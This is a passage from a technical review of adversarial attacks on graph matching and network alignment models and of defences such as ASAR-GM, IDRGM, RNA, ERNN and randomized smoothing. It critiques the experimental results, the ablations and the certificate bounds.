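Plain adversarial training provides almost all the benefit against the pixel attack, and ASAR-GM adds only 0.1 points. The combined attack, which also moves the keypoints, lowers the pixel-trained network's score by another 16.4 points but ASAR-GM's by only one. This gap would be expected if the pixel-trained network was never trained on shifted keypoints or rebuilt graphs. But ASAR-GM's training adds both shifted keypoints and a regulariser, so this comparison cannot show which of them helps.

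The C&W result is reassuring because that attack had left the undefended network with almost no correct matches, even where PGD left some. Ren and colleagues also report that increasing PGD from 20 to 50 steps made no difference to the defended networks.

They also argue that the transferred images rule out obfuscated gradients, where a network looks robust only because its gradients mislead the attacker. MI-FGSM avoids that problem because it never uses the defended network's gradients. However, the altered images exploit the weaknesses of an undefended network, and a defended one may have different weaknesses. A better test would use a separately trained ASAR-GM network to create the images. Neither result replaces an attack designed against this defence.

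On the supplement's ten sample image pairs, the defended network matched 63 of 79 keypoints correctly under the combined attack, compared with 13 for the undefended one. The defended network did poorly only on a pair of photographs of people, where it matched four of 14 keypoints correctly. Many of a person's left and right joints look alike, and the regulariser is meant to prevent confusion between similar keypoints.

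The defence's 81.1% clean accuracy and 69.6% accuracy under attack probably come from different networks, so readers should be careful about combining them. The supplement gives the clean figure for configuration 1 but doesn't specify which configuration produced the ASAR-GM column above. In a separate test, a single combined FGSM step lowered configuration 1 to 67.4%. The table's 50-step attack should do at least as much damage, yet it left accuracy at 69.6%, so the network in the table is probably configuration 3.

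In the same separate test, configuration 1 was still more vulnerable through its edge scores than through its node scores. When the pixel attack corrupted only the node scores, accuracy fell by 2.4 points, compared with 24.3 for the undefended NGMv2. When it corrupted only the edge scores, accuracy fell by 7.3 points, compared with 40.0. The defence removed about 90% of the damage through node scores and 82% of the damage through edge scores. As a result, corrupting edge scores did three times as much damage as corrupting node scores, up from 1.6 times without the defence.

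### What robustness costs on clean images

Ren and colleagues also trained PCA-GM in several ways, which makes it easier to distinguish the effects of the defence's parts. All attacks in this table use 20 PGD steps, and accuracy is again in per cent.

| Training | No attack | Pixel attack | Locality attack | Combined attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.8 | 14.0 | 31.5 | 12.6 |
| Attacked pixels | 54.5 | 54.2 | 36.7 | 36.5 |
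| Shifted keypoints | 66.2 | 46.2 | 51.1 | 38.1 |
| With the regulariser | 60.9 | 56.8 | 46.1 | 44.2 |

The version with the regulariser keeps 44.2% accuracy under the combined attack, compared with 12.6% after ordinary training. The regulariser accounts for only part of this improvement, since training on attacked pixels alone already reaches 36.5% and training on shifted keypoints reaches 38.1%. The further gain over these two methods is about six to eight points. Clean accuracy falls from 64.8% to 60.9% with the regulariser, whereas pixel training lowers it by ten points.

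Training on attacked pixels is the worst of the three defences in almost every respect. The version with the regulariser does better in all four columns, so the only reason to prefer pixel training for PCA-GM is its simplicity. Oddly, a 20-step pixel attack lowers the pixel-trained network's accuracy by only 0.3 points. The network may barely respond to small pixel changes, and so miss useful detail, but the attack may also have failed to find the harmful changes.

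Most surprisingly, training on shifted keypoints raised accuracy under the pixel attack from 14.0% to 46.2%, even though the training images had no altered pixels. Transfer in the other direction was weak, as pixel training raised accuracy under the locality attack only from 31.5% to 36.7%.

A likely reason is that moving a keypoint also changes the image features that the network extracts there. Training on shifted keypoints thus makes the network robust to changes in both the features and the graph, while training on perturbed pixels leaves every keypoint and edge in place. This would be easy to test by moving keypoints in the graph while keeping their original features.

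Which version is best depends on how often attacks happen. If a share q of image pairs suffers the combined attack and the rest are clean, the expected accuracy is 66.2 − 28.0q for the network trained on shifted keypoints and 60.9 − 16.7q for the one with the regulariser. The network with the regulariser is better only when q exceeds about 47%. That threshold falls to about 33% if the attacker changes only pixels. If the attacker moves only keypoints, the network trained on shifted keypoints is always better.

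Most photographs in ordinary use are not under attack, so training on shifted keypoints without the regulariser is the better choice for average accuracy. The regulariser might still be justified in a system whose worst failures matter more than its average, because an attacker would choose the image pairs that matter most, and an average over all pairs doesn't reflect that choice.

### Do shifted keypoints also improve clean accuracy?

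In the table, training PCA-GM on shifted keypoints raised its clean accuracy by 1.4 points, although adversarial training often lowers it. Ren and colleagues present the gain as a general advantage and recommend the locality attack for data augmentation, which enlarges a training set with altered copies of its examples. Configuration 1 of the full defence also raised NGMv2's clean accuracy, from 80.4% to 81.1%.

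The benefit is plausible, since human annotation is imprecise anyway and the new triangulations show the network a greater variety of graphs.

To find out whether the shifts had to be adversarial, Ren and colleagues trained NGMv2 with random shifts in three ways:

| Random change during training | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 80.4 |
| Move keypoints, keep the old edges | 70.9 |
| Rebuild the edges, keep the old keypoints | 79.0 |
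| Move keypoints and rebuild the edges | 80.4 |

They conclude that random noise harms generalisation while adversarial shifts improve it. The claim about random noise is too strong. The two harmful versions train the network on edges that do not fit the keypoints, a mismatch that never occurs in the clean test. The locality attack moves the keypoints and rebuilds the edges, so its proper random counterpart is the version in the last row. That version neither harmed nor improved generalisation, which does support using adversarial shifts over random ones.

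The size of that advantage is uncertain. The 81.1% for NGMv2 comes from a configuration that also includes the regulariser, which may account for some of the 0.7-point gain. The PCA-GM result tests the shifts alone, but it has no random control. Published clean figures for the undefended NGMv2 differ by 0.3 points, so repeated training runs are needed to establish whether a 0.7-point gain is meaningful.

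Comparisons on other data are mixed. Lin and colleagues list clean accuracy for the undefended NGMv2 and for ASAR-GM on three datasets, including SPair-71k, a collection of about 71,000 image pairs:

| Dataset | NGMv2 | ASAR-GM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | 80.1 | 81.1 | +1.0 |
| SPair-71k | 80.2 | 83.1 | +2.9 |
| Willow | 97.5 | 94.2 | −3.3 |

The claim that the defence improves clean accuracy holds for two of the three datasets. The gain on SPair-71k is substantial, but accuracy on Willow drops substantially, mostly because of ducks (from 93.4% to 84.0%) and cars (from 97.4% to 92.5%). Willow has only 20 training images per class, which may be too few for the network to learn both to match clean images and to withstand attacks.

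Resistance to small changes also seems to help little with large ones. On SPair-71k pairs with similar viewpoints, ASAR-GM scored 86.5% and BB-GM scored 84.7%. On the pairs with the most different viewpoints, ASAR-GM scored 72.5%, BB-GM 73.6% and COMMON 76.4%. COMMON is therefore the better supported choice for a user who expects large differences in viewpoint and no attacker.

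## Can network alignment detect or undo changed edges?

An attack on network alignment changes edges, so a defender can try to identify the affected nodes or repair their edges before matching. Two defences from 2021 take these approaches. Both beat the alternatives in their own tests, but accuracy is still low, and the gains have weaker support in theory than in experiments.

### Two ways to move a node

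Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2021), a different team from the one behind ASAR-GM, present a defence called IDRGM in *Integrated Defense for Resilient Graph Matching*. They distinguish two attacks on a node's embedding. A dispersion attack pushes true partners in different graphs apart. An assembly attack moves a node into a dense group of similar nodes in its own graph, as GMA does, so that one of them becomes the closest match.

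IDRGM can match more than two graphs at once. For K graphs, it gives every node a vector of K − 1 numbers. Training makes the vectors point in the same direction for nodes known to match across graphs and for linked nodes within a graph, and it pushes the vectors of unlinked nodes apart.

### Looking for regular simplexes

Suppose K partners start at the same point and an attacker can move each of them by up to ε. The attacker spreads them as widely as possible by placing them at the corners of a regular simplex, which are all equally far apart (an equilateral triangle for three points, a regular tetrahedron for four). IDRGM assumes the converse and treats nodes from K graphs as partners that an attacker has pushed apart if they form a regular simplex of about the right size.

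The test works as follows:

1. Subtract the average of the K vectors from each one, which gives centred vectors w₁ to w_K.
2. Let R be their average length, and let r = R/(K − 1).
3. In a regular simplex, any two centred vectors have the inner product −(K − 1)r². Sample some pairs and compute the regularity score

τ = average of exp(−π · (wⱼ · wₖ + (K − 1)r²)²)

The score is 1 for a regular simplex and is meant to approach 0 for an irregular one. IDRGM then multiplies the ordinary matching loss by

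1 − τ · h(ε + 4 − R)

where h is the sigmoid function, which rises from 0 to 1, and ε is the average of R over the known matches. Since h(4) = 0.982, a regular simplex with R = ε has its loss multiplied by 0.018. The same product serves as the distance between candidates, so nodes in this arrangement count as a nearly perfect match however far apart they are within the budget.

### The geometry with two or three graphs

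Most alignment tasks involve two graphs, and in that case the test cannot distinguish matching nodes from non-matching ones. With K = 2, each vector is a single number. If the two numbers are a and b, the centred values are (a − b)/2 and (b − a)/2, so R and r both equal |a − b|/2. The inner product is −(a − b)²/4, which equals −r². The bracket in the formula is therefore 0 and τ = 1 for any a and b, because any two points form a regular simplex.

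Ren and colleagues argue that unrelated nodes are unlikely to form a nearly regular simplex, especially when K is large, but the experiments used three graphs, which gives vectors in a plane, where this happens easily. For any pair of nodes from the first two graphs, there are two positions where a third node would complete an equilateral triangle. One of the graphs has 11,019 nodes. If these were spread evenly over a square of side 1, the nearest node to any position in it would typically be about 0.005 away. So nearly every pair of unrelated nodes has some third node that almost completes the triangle, as long as one of the two positions lies inside the square. With ten graphs and nine dimensions, the typical distance would be about 0.3, so the argument becomes stronger with more graphs, but nobody tested it there.

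The score also depends on size as well as shape. Three points on a straight line, with equal steps of length s between them, are as far from an equilateral triangle as three points can be. Averaged over all three pairs, their scores are:

| Step s | Regularity score τ |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.994 |
| 1 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.000002 |

Dividing the inner products by r² before comparing them would fix this. Without that correction, every sufficiently small group of points passes as regular, including three unattacked partners, whose vectors all coincide, so the centred vectors are zero and τ = 1. Ren and colleagues state that τ is close to 0 for clean partners, but they overlook the centring. The mistake does little direct harm, because the matching loss of coinciding partners is zero anyway, but τ does not indicate whether an attack took place.

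For attacks that change only some of the graphs, IDRGM has a heuristic that drops any node whose inner products look wrong and tests the rest. With three graphs, dropping one node leaves two, and two nodes always pass the test.

Two dimensions are also very few for telling nodes apart. The matching loss compares only the directions of vectors, and in two dimensions a direction is a single angle. If 10,900 nodes are spread around a full circle, the average gap between adjacent directions is 0.033 degrees. Ranking the right partner first for about a third of the nodes would be remarkable with gaps this small, so the software may well use more dimensions than the published formulas do.

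### Spreading out the crowds

Against assembly attacks, IDRGM looks for the densest groups in each graph and pushes their members apart. It first estimates how the embeddings are distributed. An attack could give them almost any distribution, so Ren and colleagues use phase-type distributions, which can approximate any distribution of positive numbers. A phase-type distribution describes how long a random process takes to finish when it jumps between several states before reaching a final one:

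F(x) = 1 − α e^(Tx) 1

F(x) is the probability that the process has finished by time x. The row α holds the probabilities of starting in each state, the matrix T holds the jump rates, and the last symbol is a column of ones. With a single state, this is the exponential distribution.

The fitting step removes some of this flexibility. To simplify the calculation, the method uses the same bound x in every dimension, so a cluster of nodes near (0.2, 0.8) produces the same counts as one near (0.8, 0.2), and the fit cannot distinguish them. The formulas for the best parameters also use the inverse of a vector, which, as the paper notes, does not exist. In two dimensions, a kernel density estimate like GMA's would be simpler and would show where the nodes are concentrated.

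IDRGM starts from random nodes and moves towards areas of higher estimated density to find several peaks. It takes the nearest neighbours around each peak, computes the average distance d between them, and adds 1/d to the training loss. This encourages the neighbours to spread out, since increasing d from 0.1 to 0.5 reduces the term from 10 to 2. The matching loss keeps true partners together, so in principle the dense regions spread out without losing the correct matches.

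Lengthening the vectors can lower this term without separating anyone. Doubling the length of every vector halves 1/d but leaves the angles unchanged, and the matching loss depends only on angles. The simplex factor depends on length and may discourage this, though it was not designed to.

### What IDRGM achieved

The experiments used three snapshots each of the autonomous systems (AS) network, CAIDA (another map of relationships between internet networks) and the DBLP co-author graph. The models trained on a random 30% of the known matches, and the scores are averages over five such selections. The study used GMA, random changes and NEA, an attack designed to damage node embeddings within a single graph. Each attack changed 5% of the edges.

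IDRGM was compared with eight other methods: six alignment methods and two neural networks whose design limits how far a change in the input can spread. The table shows Hits@1 in per cent for IDRGM and for the best of the other methods in each case.

| Networks | Random: best rival | Random: IDRGM | NEA: best rival | NEA: IDRGM | GMA: best rival | GMA: IDRGM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AS | 25.2 | 30.7 | 24.5 | 31.3 | 23.3 | 32.1 |
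| CAIDA | 27.9 | 33.8 | 25.1 | 31.7 | 24.1 | 30.5 |
| DBLP | 21.7 | 24.3 | 18.0 | 22.7 | 20.8 | 23.4 |

IDRGM scored highest in every comparison, by an average of 5.5 percentage points, but its scores were still low. On AS under GMA, its Hits@1 of 32.1% means that roughly 3,800 of the 5,560 test matches were wrong, too many to safely merge user accounts or protein data. Some of the competing methods' scores are strange. DGMC reached only 1.3% on AS under GMA, although it matched 45.1% correctly under the same attack in the GMA study, with less training data.

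The attacks hardly seem to matter on AS. IDRGM did slightly better under GMA than under random changes, although GMA did far more damage than random changes in its own study. Either the defence neutralises GMA almost completely, or GMA was poorly suited to attacking this model, or something other than the attack limits the accuracy. Scores on unchanged graphs would help decide between these explanations, but the comparison in the table doesn't include any. In the paper's separate tests with 0% to 25% of edges changed, all methods lost accuracy as the changes increased, IDRGM the most slowly.

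IDRGM does considerably better with more training data. On AS, its advantage became obvious only when it trained on at least 15% of the known matches, and its lowest score at training shares between 5% and 25% was just above 5%. The main test used 30%, which is therefore a favourable setting and three times the share used in the GMA study.

Ren and colleagues also tested the defence with either half removed and with both removed. The full version did best, simplex detection alone usually came second, node separation alone came third, and the version with neither came last. Their explanation is that matching depends mainly on links between graphs, so dispersion attacks are the greater threat.

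The calculations above make that explanation doubtful. None of the three attacks in the experiments was a pure dispersion attack, and Hits@1 does not measure how often the detector recognises one. The simplex factor may instead help because it nearly cancels the loss for partners that are already close and keeps it for partners far apart, so training concentrates on the hard cases. Testing a version with τ fixed at 1, which keeps this effect of distance but ignores shape, would show whether the simplexes contribute anything.

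### Making stronger attacks to train on

In *Robust Network Alignment via Attack Signal Scaling and Adversarial Perturbation Elimination*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2021) try to undo changes to a network's edges. Their method, RNA, cleans each node's edges and then passes them to a trained alignment model. RNA doesn't alter that model, so it can protect different models without retraining them. Zhang's dissertation includes this work as a chapter.

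The cleaner learns from examples of damage, and it would learn little from weak attacks, so RNA starts with an improved PGD attack called SSPGD. Like EAA, the attack on knowledge graphs, SSPGD rescales the model's output when computing gradients so that they don't vanish.

SSPGD chooses the scaling factor in two steps. The first uses dynamical isometry, a property of networks through which signals pass at nearly constant strength. In such a network, the singular values of the Jacobian, the matrix that records how every output responds to every input, are all close to 1. Each singular value is the factor by which the matrix stretches a change in a particular direction. SSPGD divides the output by the average singular value, so singular values of 0.2 and 0.6, which average 0.4, become 0.5 and 1.5.

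Their average is now 1, but one is still three times the other. Scaling both by the same number can't change that ratio, so the method corrects the overall strength of the signal but does not produce strict isometry.

The second step prevents the sigmoid in the loss from flattening out. Let c be the highest similarity score, d the length of the shortest node vector, and η a threshold, which was 0.4 in the experiments. The theory requires the scale α to satisfy

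α < (1/c) · log((d − η)/η)

A node with one edge has a vector of length 1. With c = 10 and d = 1, the limit is log(1.5)/10, or about 0.041. The score of 10 shrinks to about 0.41, and the slope of the loss with respect to the score rises from 0.000045 to 0.4. But the smaller scale also weakens the signal passed back to the edges, so the method has to balance the two steps.

With 5% of edges changed, and at most two per attacked node, SSPGD raised the mismatching rate by an average of 9.6 percentage points over plain PGD. Its average gain over GMA, a stronger attack than PGD, was only 2.2 points across nine combinations of networks and models. SSPGD beat GMA in eight of them, and GMA led by 1.1 points in the other, DGMC on AS. The clean, random and GMA figures are identical to those in the GMA study, which suggests that the team reused them instead of rerunning those experiments.

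### Cleaning the edges

The cleaner receives a node's altered row of the adjacency matrix and produces a new row. In the design, a recurrent neural network called an LSTM does this one entry at a time:

P(clean row | attacked row) = Πₖ p(entry k | earlier clean entries, attacked row)

An LSTM reads a sequence and keeps a memory of what came before. This suits text better than adjacency rows, whose entries are ordered only by the arbitrary numbering of the nodes. A row in the AS network would also take 10,900 steps. In the implementation, Zhang replaces the LSTM with an ordinary neural network that has a single hidden layer of 500 neurons, so the results are for this simpler cleaner.

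The cleaner's task is demanding. The average AS node has about 5.7 edges, so nearly all of the 10,900 entries in its row should be 0. If the cleaner wrongly changed 0.1% of those zeros to ones, it would add about 11 false edges per node, more than the average node has. Most nodes also need little or no repair. At two changes per attacked node, a budget of 5% covers about 780 target nodes, or 7% of the first AS network, although each change also alters the row of the node at the other end.

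The cleaner learns from the alignment loss on the cleaned rows, averaged over possible changes. Zhang proves that this loss is lowest when the cleaner returns whichever permitted version of the two nodes is easiest to align, which is not necessarily the original. A cleaner trained on this loss alone could therefore invent edges that make the known pairs look alike but help little with other nodes.

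RNA therefore adds a term based on the Dirac delta, an idealised distribution that puts all its probability on one point, here the original row. If the cleaner always returned that row, the defence loss would equal the ordinary loss on clean data, as another of the dissertation's theorems shows. This is a statement about a perfect cleaner, though, and offers no guarantee that training will produce one. In practice RNA replaces the delta with a smooth bump:

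bump(x) = 4e^(−4x) / (1 + e^(−4x))²

Here x is the error in one entry, and a row's score is the product of its entries' scores. A correct entry scores 1 and a completely wrong one scores 0.07, so two completely wrong entries reduce the score of an otherwise perfect row to 0.005.

Even a well-trained cleaner has to guess which edges were changed. In the earlier example of five people and six accounts, person T gained a link to account 1 and lost the link to account 5, but the altered row could just as well belong to someone who really has those links. The cleaner can only use regularities, such as which accounts often share followers and which edges the training attack tends to change.

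### How much of the damage does cleaning undo?

Zhou and colleagues compared RNA with three general methods for cleaning attacked graphs. GCN-Jaccard deletes edges between nodes that have few neighbours in common, so it cannot restore an edge that the attacker removed. GCN-SVD keeps only the main patterns of the adjacency matrix. Pro-GNN learns a cleaned graph together with the model that will use it. The tests covered three alignment models under random changes, GMA and a low-rank attack called LowBlow. RNA did best in most tests, with average gains in Precision@30 of 15.2% for SNNA, 20.3% for CrossMNA and 8.9% for DGMC.

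The RNA cleaner was trained on SSPGD's changes but also helped against other attacks, so it did not simply memorise one pattern of changes.

In a separate test with 5% of edges changed, the team added the parts of the method one at a time. The last three columns below show Precision@30. For comparison, the third column shows how often the undefended models matched nodes correctly on clean networks, calculated from the mismatching rates. All figures are percentages.

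| Networks | Model | Clean: correct match | Attacked: basic cleaner | With delta term | Full RNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AS | SNNA | 46.1 | 35.5 | 41.7 | 45.4 |
| AS | CrossMNA | 53.4 | 40.8 | 45.6 | 50.8 |
| AS | DGMC | 65.3 | 54.1 | 58.2 | 62.4 |
| SNS | SNNA | 54.8 | 47.4 | 49.5 | 52.3 |
| SNS | CrossMNA | 49.6 | 43.6 | 46.9 | 48.5 |
| SNS | DGMC | 58.4 | 51.2 | 52.8 | 56.2 |
| DBLP | SNNA | 43.9 | 25.3 | 29.4 | 31.6 |
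| DBLP | CrossMNA | 48.1 | 23.8 | 26.9 | 30.9 |
| DBLP | DGMC | 36.8 | 25.4 | 27.3 | 28.7 |

The delta term adds 3.5 points on average, and training on SSPGD's attacks adds another 3.2. Both parts help in all nine rows, which is better evidence for the design than IDRGM's ablation provides.

RNA undoes only part of the damage. In every row, the full defence places the true match among 30 candidates less often than the undefended models ranked it first on clean networks, even though ranking it first is much harder. If both measures use the same ranking, the defended models must rank the true match first even less often. On DBLP, at least 8 to 17 percentage points remain lost, and the true loss is probably much larger.

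Neither defence was tested against an attacker who knew about it. Against RNA, such an attacker could follow the gradient through both the cleaner and the alignment model, which would not be difficult because the cleaner in the experiments is an ordinary differentiable network. Against IDRGM, the attacker could move partners into shapes that score badly for regularity. The two defences have also not been compared directly, and their experiments used different numbers of graphs, different shares of training data and different measures. Yang Zhou of Auburn University is an author of both papers, so a joint test should have been feasible.

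### Alignment methods built for noise

Other methods are designed to tolerate faulty edges without assuming an attacker. *Adaptive Network Alignment with Unsupervised and Multi-order Convolutional Networks* (Huynh, Tong and colleagues, 2020) introduced GAlign, which needs no known matches. It makes copies of each network with random changes to edges and attributes, and trains a graph neural network to give each node nearly the same vector in the original and the copy. After training, it looks for stable nodes, whose best match is the same at every layer of the neural network, and gives them more influence over their neighbours.

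Huynh and colleagues tested network alignment under random damage, although their paper uses the term "adversarial conditions". When they removed 10% to 50% of edges at random, the share of nodes matched correctly fell from nearly 100% to around 80%. Random changes to attributes lowered it to 60%. Training on altered copies seems to contribute little on real networks, since leaving it out lowered accuracy by only about half a point on two pairs. Omitting the search for stable nodes lowered accuracy by 21 points on a pair of film databases.

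During training, GAlign ignores any node whose vector moves further than a set threshold, on the grounds that such a large change may have destroyed the node's neighbourhood. Attackers look for small edits that move a vector a long way, so training may skip the cases that matter most for resisting attack.

*RANA* (Nan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that helps choose which node pairs a human annotator should check. It prioritises influential pairs whose neighbours have similar attributes, since a link between very different nodes is more likely to be false. If the annotator's answer conflicts with the model's prediction, the annotator checks the most similar other pair, and the method uses that answer to resolve the conflict.

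On a pair of networks from the Chinese site Douban, Nan and colleagues added between 5% and 25% false edges. RANA's accuracy fell from 70.6% to 70.0%, while four other ways of choosing pairs lost between 1.0 and 1.8 points. RANA also did better than the others at every annotator accuracy they tested, from 60% to 90%. But the false-edge test was mild, since even the worst-affected method lost less than two points after a quarter more edges were added. GMA did far more damage by changing only 5% of edges, though on other networks and with other models. An attacker could also satisfy RANA's preference for similar neighbours by adding false links only between nodes with similar attributes.

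## Can a matching model come with a guarantee?

Researchers have tested every defence so far only against the attacks they thought to run. ASAR-GM, for instance, kept most of its accuracy under the published attacks, but a better attack might still break it. A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated budget can alter a particular answer. Researchers have sought such proofs for matching by limiting how far an embedding can move, by averaging a matcher's answers over random noise, and by designing algorithms that need no training.

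### How far can an embedding move?

Suppose a network F turns each node's input into an embedding and matches the node to the nearest candidate in the other graph. If F has Lipschitz constant L, changing the input by a distance δ moves the embedding by at most Lδ. Let d₁ be the distance to the nearest candidate and d₂ the distance to the second nearest. After the change, the nearest candidate is at most d₁ + Lδ away and every other candidate is at least d₂ − Lδ away. The match therefore survives if d₁ + Lδ < d₂ − Lδ, which means

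2Lδ < d₂ − d₁

With L = 1, d₁ = 0.3 and d₂ = 0.9, no change smaller than 0.3 can alter the match. If the attacker can also change each candidate's input by up to δ, the condition becomes 4Lδ < d₂ − d₁, and the guarantee covers only changes smaller than 0.15.

Edge flips are much harder to certify against. If the input is a node's row of 0s and 1s in the adjacency matrix, one flipped edge changes the row by a distance of 1, and k flipped edges change it by √k. With L = 1, a certificate against a single flip requires a gap of more than 2. But many matchers give every embedding length 1, and two such vectors are never more than 2 apart, so the gap can't exceed 2 and none of their matches can be certified.

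Scaling the input seems to solve the problem. If every row is divided by 10, one flip has a size of only 0.1 and the gap needs to exceed only 0.2. However, scaling also brings the candidates closer together. If the rows of the two nearest candidates differ in m entries, their embeddings are now at most 0.1√m apart, and the gap between d₁ and d₂ can't be larger than that. A certificate against k flips then requires 0.2√k < 0.1√m, or

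m > 4k

The scaling factor cancels out, so a certificate against one flipped edge is possible only if every rival's row differs from the best candidate's in at least five entries. The rows of two accounts with two friends each differ in at most four entries. So if a matcher uses only these rows, nodes with very few edges can't get a certificate of this kind, and sparse networks have many such nodes.

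The condition is also stricter than necessary. Person T, from the earlier example of five people and six accounts, had a distance of 0 to the true partner and √3 ≈ 1.73 to the nearest wrong candidate. That gap is less than 2, so T gets no certificate against a single changed link. Yet T is still matched correctly after any of the six possible single changes, because each puts T at distance 1 from the true partner and at least √2 from any other candidate. The condition also guards against a move of length 1 straight toward the wrong candidate, which would break the match, but changing a single link cannot move T in that direction.

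### ERNN: a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1

Ordinary training puts no limit on L. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix and then applies a nonlinear activation function. Multiplying together the largest stretch of every weight matrix and the steepest slope of every activation function gives an upper bound on L. If each of ten layers can triple a change in its input, the bound is 3¹⁰ = 59,049.

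*Expressive 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks for Robust Multiple Graph Learning against Adversarial Attacks* (Zhao et al., 2021) presents ERNN, which is designed to keep this product at 1. In layer l, the activation has slope K and the weight matrix can stretch a vector by at most 1/K. For example, if K = 2, the activation may double a change, but the weights at least halve it.

To control the weights, ERNN multiplies the matrix W by K and finds the nearest matrix whose singular values all equal 1. If A = KW, that matrix is

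B = A(AᵀA)^(−1/2)

and the layer uses B/K as its weights. Singular values of 0.5 and 1.5 both become 1, which the simple rescaling in SSPGD could not achieve. Three or four rounds of a fast approximation are enough in each forward pass.

The activation comes from the Weibull distribution, which engineers use to model when parts fail. For one component of it, the formula is:

f(z) = 1 − exp(−((z − μ)/λ)^α) if z ≥ μ, and f(z) = Kz if z < μ

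With α = 1, μ = 0 and λ = 1/K, the two pieces meet smoothly and the slope never exceeds K. Other settings break the guarantee. If μ is 0.1 and K is 2, the function drops from 0.2 to 0 at z = μ, so it has no Lipschitz constant. If α is below 1, the slope just above μ grows without limit. ERNN solves for λ numerically so that the steepest slope in the layer equals K. If it recomputes λ for each input, an attack also changes λ, and a bound that treats λ as fixed does not account for that change.

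Zhao and colleagues argue that K should be larger than 1 and depend on the graphs, because this lets the network represent more complicated functions. But dividing the weights by K has the same effect as stretching the activation's curve horizontally by K and adjusting the constants added in each layer, so any ERNN layer is equivalent to one with K = 1 and a different curve. In the experiments, the full version did better than one with K fixed at 1, presumably because of the shape of the curve.

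The bound seems to hold in practice. The table shows the computed Lipschitz constants and the Hits@1 that ERNN exceeded under each of three attacks: random changes, NEA and GMA. Each attack changed 5% of edges.

| Networks | L, ordinary network | L, ERNN | Hits@1 of ERNN, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| AS | 2,880 | 0.910 | 24.9% |
| CAIDA | 1,530 | 0.968 | 35.2% |
| DBLP | 1,260 | 0.955 | 17.5% |

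ERNN beat eight other methods, including two earlier networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1, in most tests. It also beat versions of itself with a standard activation or no Lipschitz bound, so the bound probably helps. Still, about three quarters of its matches on AS could be wrong. IDRGM's lowest scores were higher than ERNN's on AS and DBLP but lower on CAIDA, although IDRGM matched three graphs at once.

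These scores are empirical measurements, like those of any other defence. A certificate also needs a wide gap between candidates, and the experiments don't measure how many matches have one. ERNN's matching loss doesn't encourage one either, because it pulls true partners together but has no term that pushes wrong candidates away. A network that gave every node the same embedding would be useless, yet its matching loss and Lipschitz constant would both be zero. Adding a penalty for small gaps, as COMMON's contrastive loss in effect does, would be an obvious next step.

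The proof also assumes that the weights stay fixed. Network alignment methods usually train on the edited networks, so the attack can change F itself. A Lipschitz constant of 1 ensures that the output of each trained version of F changes by no more than its input does, but two versions trained on different edges may give completely different outputs for the same input.

### Voting over random noise

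Randomized smoothing works with almost any model, because it leaves the inside of the network alone. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, runs the model on each copy, and returns the most common answer. If that answer has a probability p of more than one half, no change shorter than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter it. Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9 give a radius of about 0.64.

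The formula comes from the worst possible model, in which the noisy copies that give the top answer all lie on one side of a flat boundary. Moving the input a distance r towards the boundary lowers the top answer's probability from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above one half as long as r is less than R. *AuditVotes* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives a version that also uses the runner-up's probability, which yields a larger radius when the remaining votes are split among several answers.

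The true p is unknown, so the method estimates a lower bound on it from samples. Even if 1,000 noisy copies all agreed, the bound at 99.9% confidence would be about 0.993, which limits R to 2.46σ.

These radii are small compared with the changes made by attacks on visual matchers. With brightness scaled from 0 to 1, changing each of the 196,608 brightness values in a colour image by 8/255 gives a total length of 13.9. A radius of 0.64 covers an even change of only about 0.4/255 per value. The locality attack changes fewer numbers, but moving nine keypoints by 8 pixels along both axes still gives a length of 33.9 pixels. With 1,000 samples, a certificate against that would need σ of at least 13.8 pixels, so the random shifts would often be larger than the attacker's.

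Edges need a different kind of noise, since adding 0.3 to an absent edge doesn't produce a graph. One solution is to add each missing edge with a small probability and delete each existing edge with a different probability. Lai and colleagues note that adding edges with a probability of only 0.1 can push a node classifier's accuracy below 50%. On the first AS network, that probability would give each node about 1,090 false edges, compared with an average of 5.7 real ones.

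*AuditVotes* cleans each noisy graph before the model sees it and counts only confident votes. On Citeseer, a network of linked publications, the cleaning raised accuracy on unattacked data from 14.7% to 70.9%. With both steps, 72.6% of nodes had a correct label that provably would not change if 20 edges were inserted. However, the cleaning uses node features to estimate which edges are plausible, and many alignment datasets contain only edges. Another limitation is that Lai and colleagues tested classification, where the model chooses among a few classes, while a matching model chooses among thousands of candidates.

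### What should a smoothed matcher certify?

A matcher takes two inputs, and an attacker may change both. Adding noise to both inputs extends the certificate to this case, but the radius R then applies to the combined change. If R is 0.64 and the attacker changes both inputs equally, the certificate covers changes of only up to 0.45 in each.

The output causes more trouble. Nine keypoints allow 362,880 one-to-one matchings, and if each counts as a separate class, small disagreements split the vote. Suppose 55% of the noisy copies produce the same matching and each of the others differs from it by one swap, with the swaps spread evenly over the keypoints. A swap affects two of the nine keypoints, so each keypoint keeps its usual partner in 90% of copies. What the matcher can certify then depends on what the votes count:

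| A vote counts if | Share of votes | Radius with σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| the whole matching is the same | 55% | 0.06 |
| a given keypoint has the same partner | 90% | 0.64 |
| at least seven of nine partners are the same | 100% | 1.23 |

The first two radii treat the shares as exact, and the last uses the limit for 1,000 samples.

Voting on each keypoint separately can't give two keypoints the same partner, because the matching for each noisy copy is one-to-one and two keypoints can't both get more than half the votes for the same partner. Each keypoint's certificate covers every change within the radius, so the whole matching is also safe up to 0.64. This simple method would be a good baseline for more elaborate ones.

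The last row gives the largest radius but a weaker guarantee, because the certificate bounds how far the output can move instead of proving that it stays the same. *Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein) developed certificates of this type for outputs such as sets and images. For a matching, the distance could be the number of keypoints that change partners.

Shao and colleagues (2024) apply smoothing to visual graph matching in *Certified Robustness on Visual Graph Matching via Searching Optimal Smoothing Range*. Their method, CR-OSRS, groups similar matchings, picks a central one, and checks whether more than half of the noisy copies of the input produce a matching close enough to it. The certificate proves that this remains true for every change to the input within a certain region.

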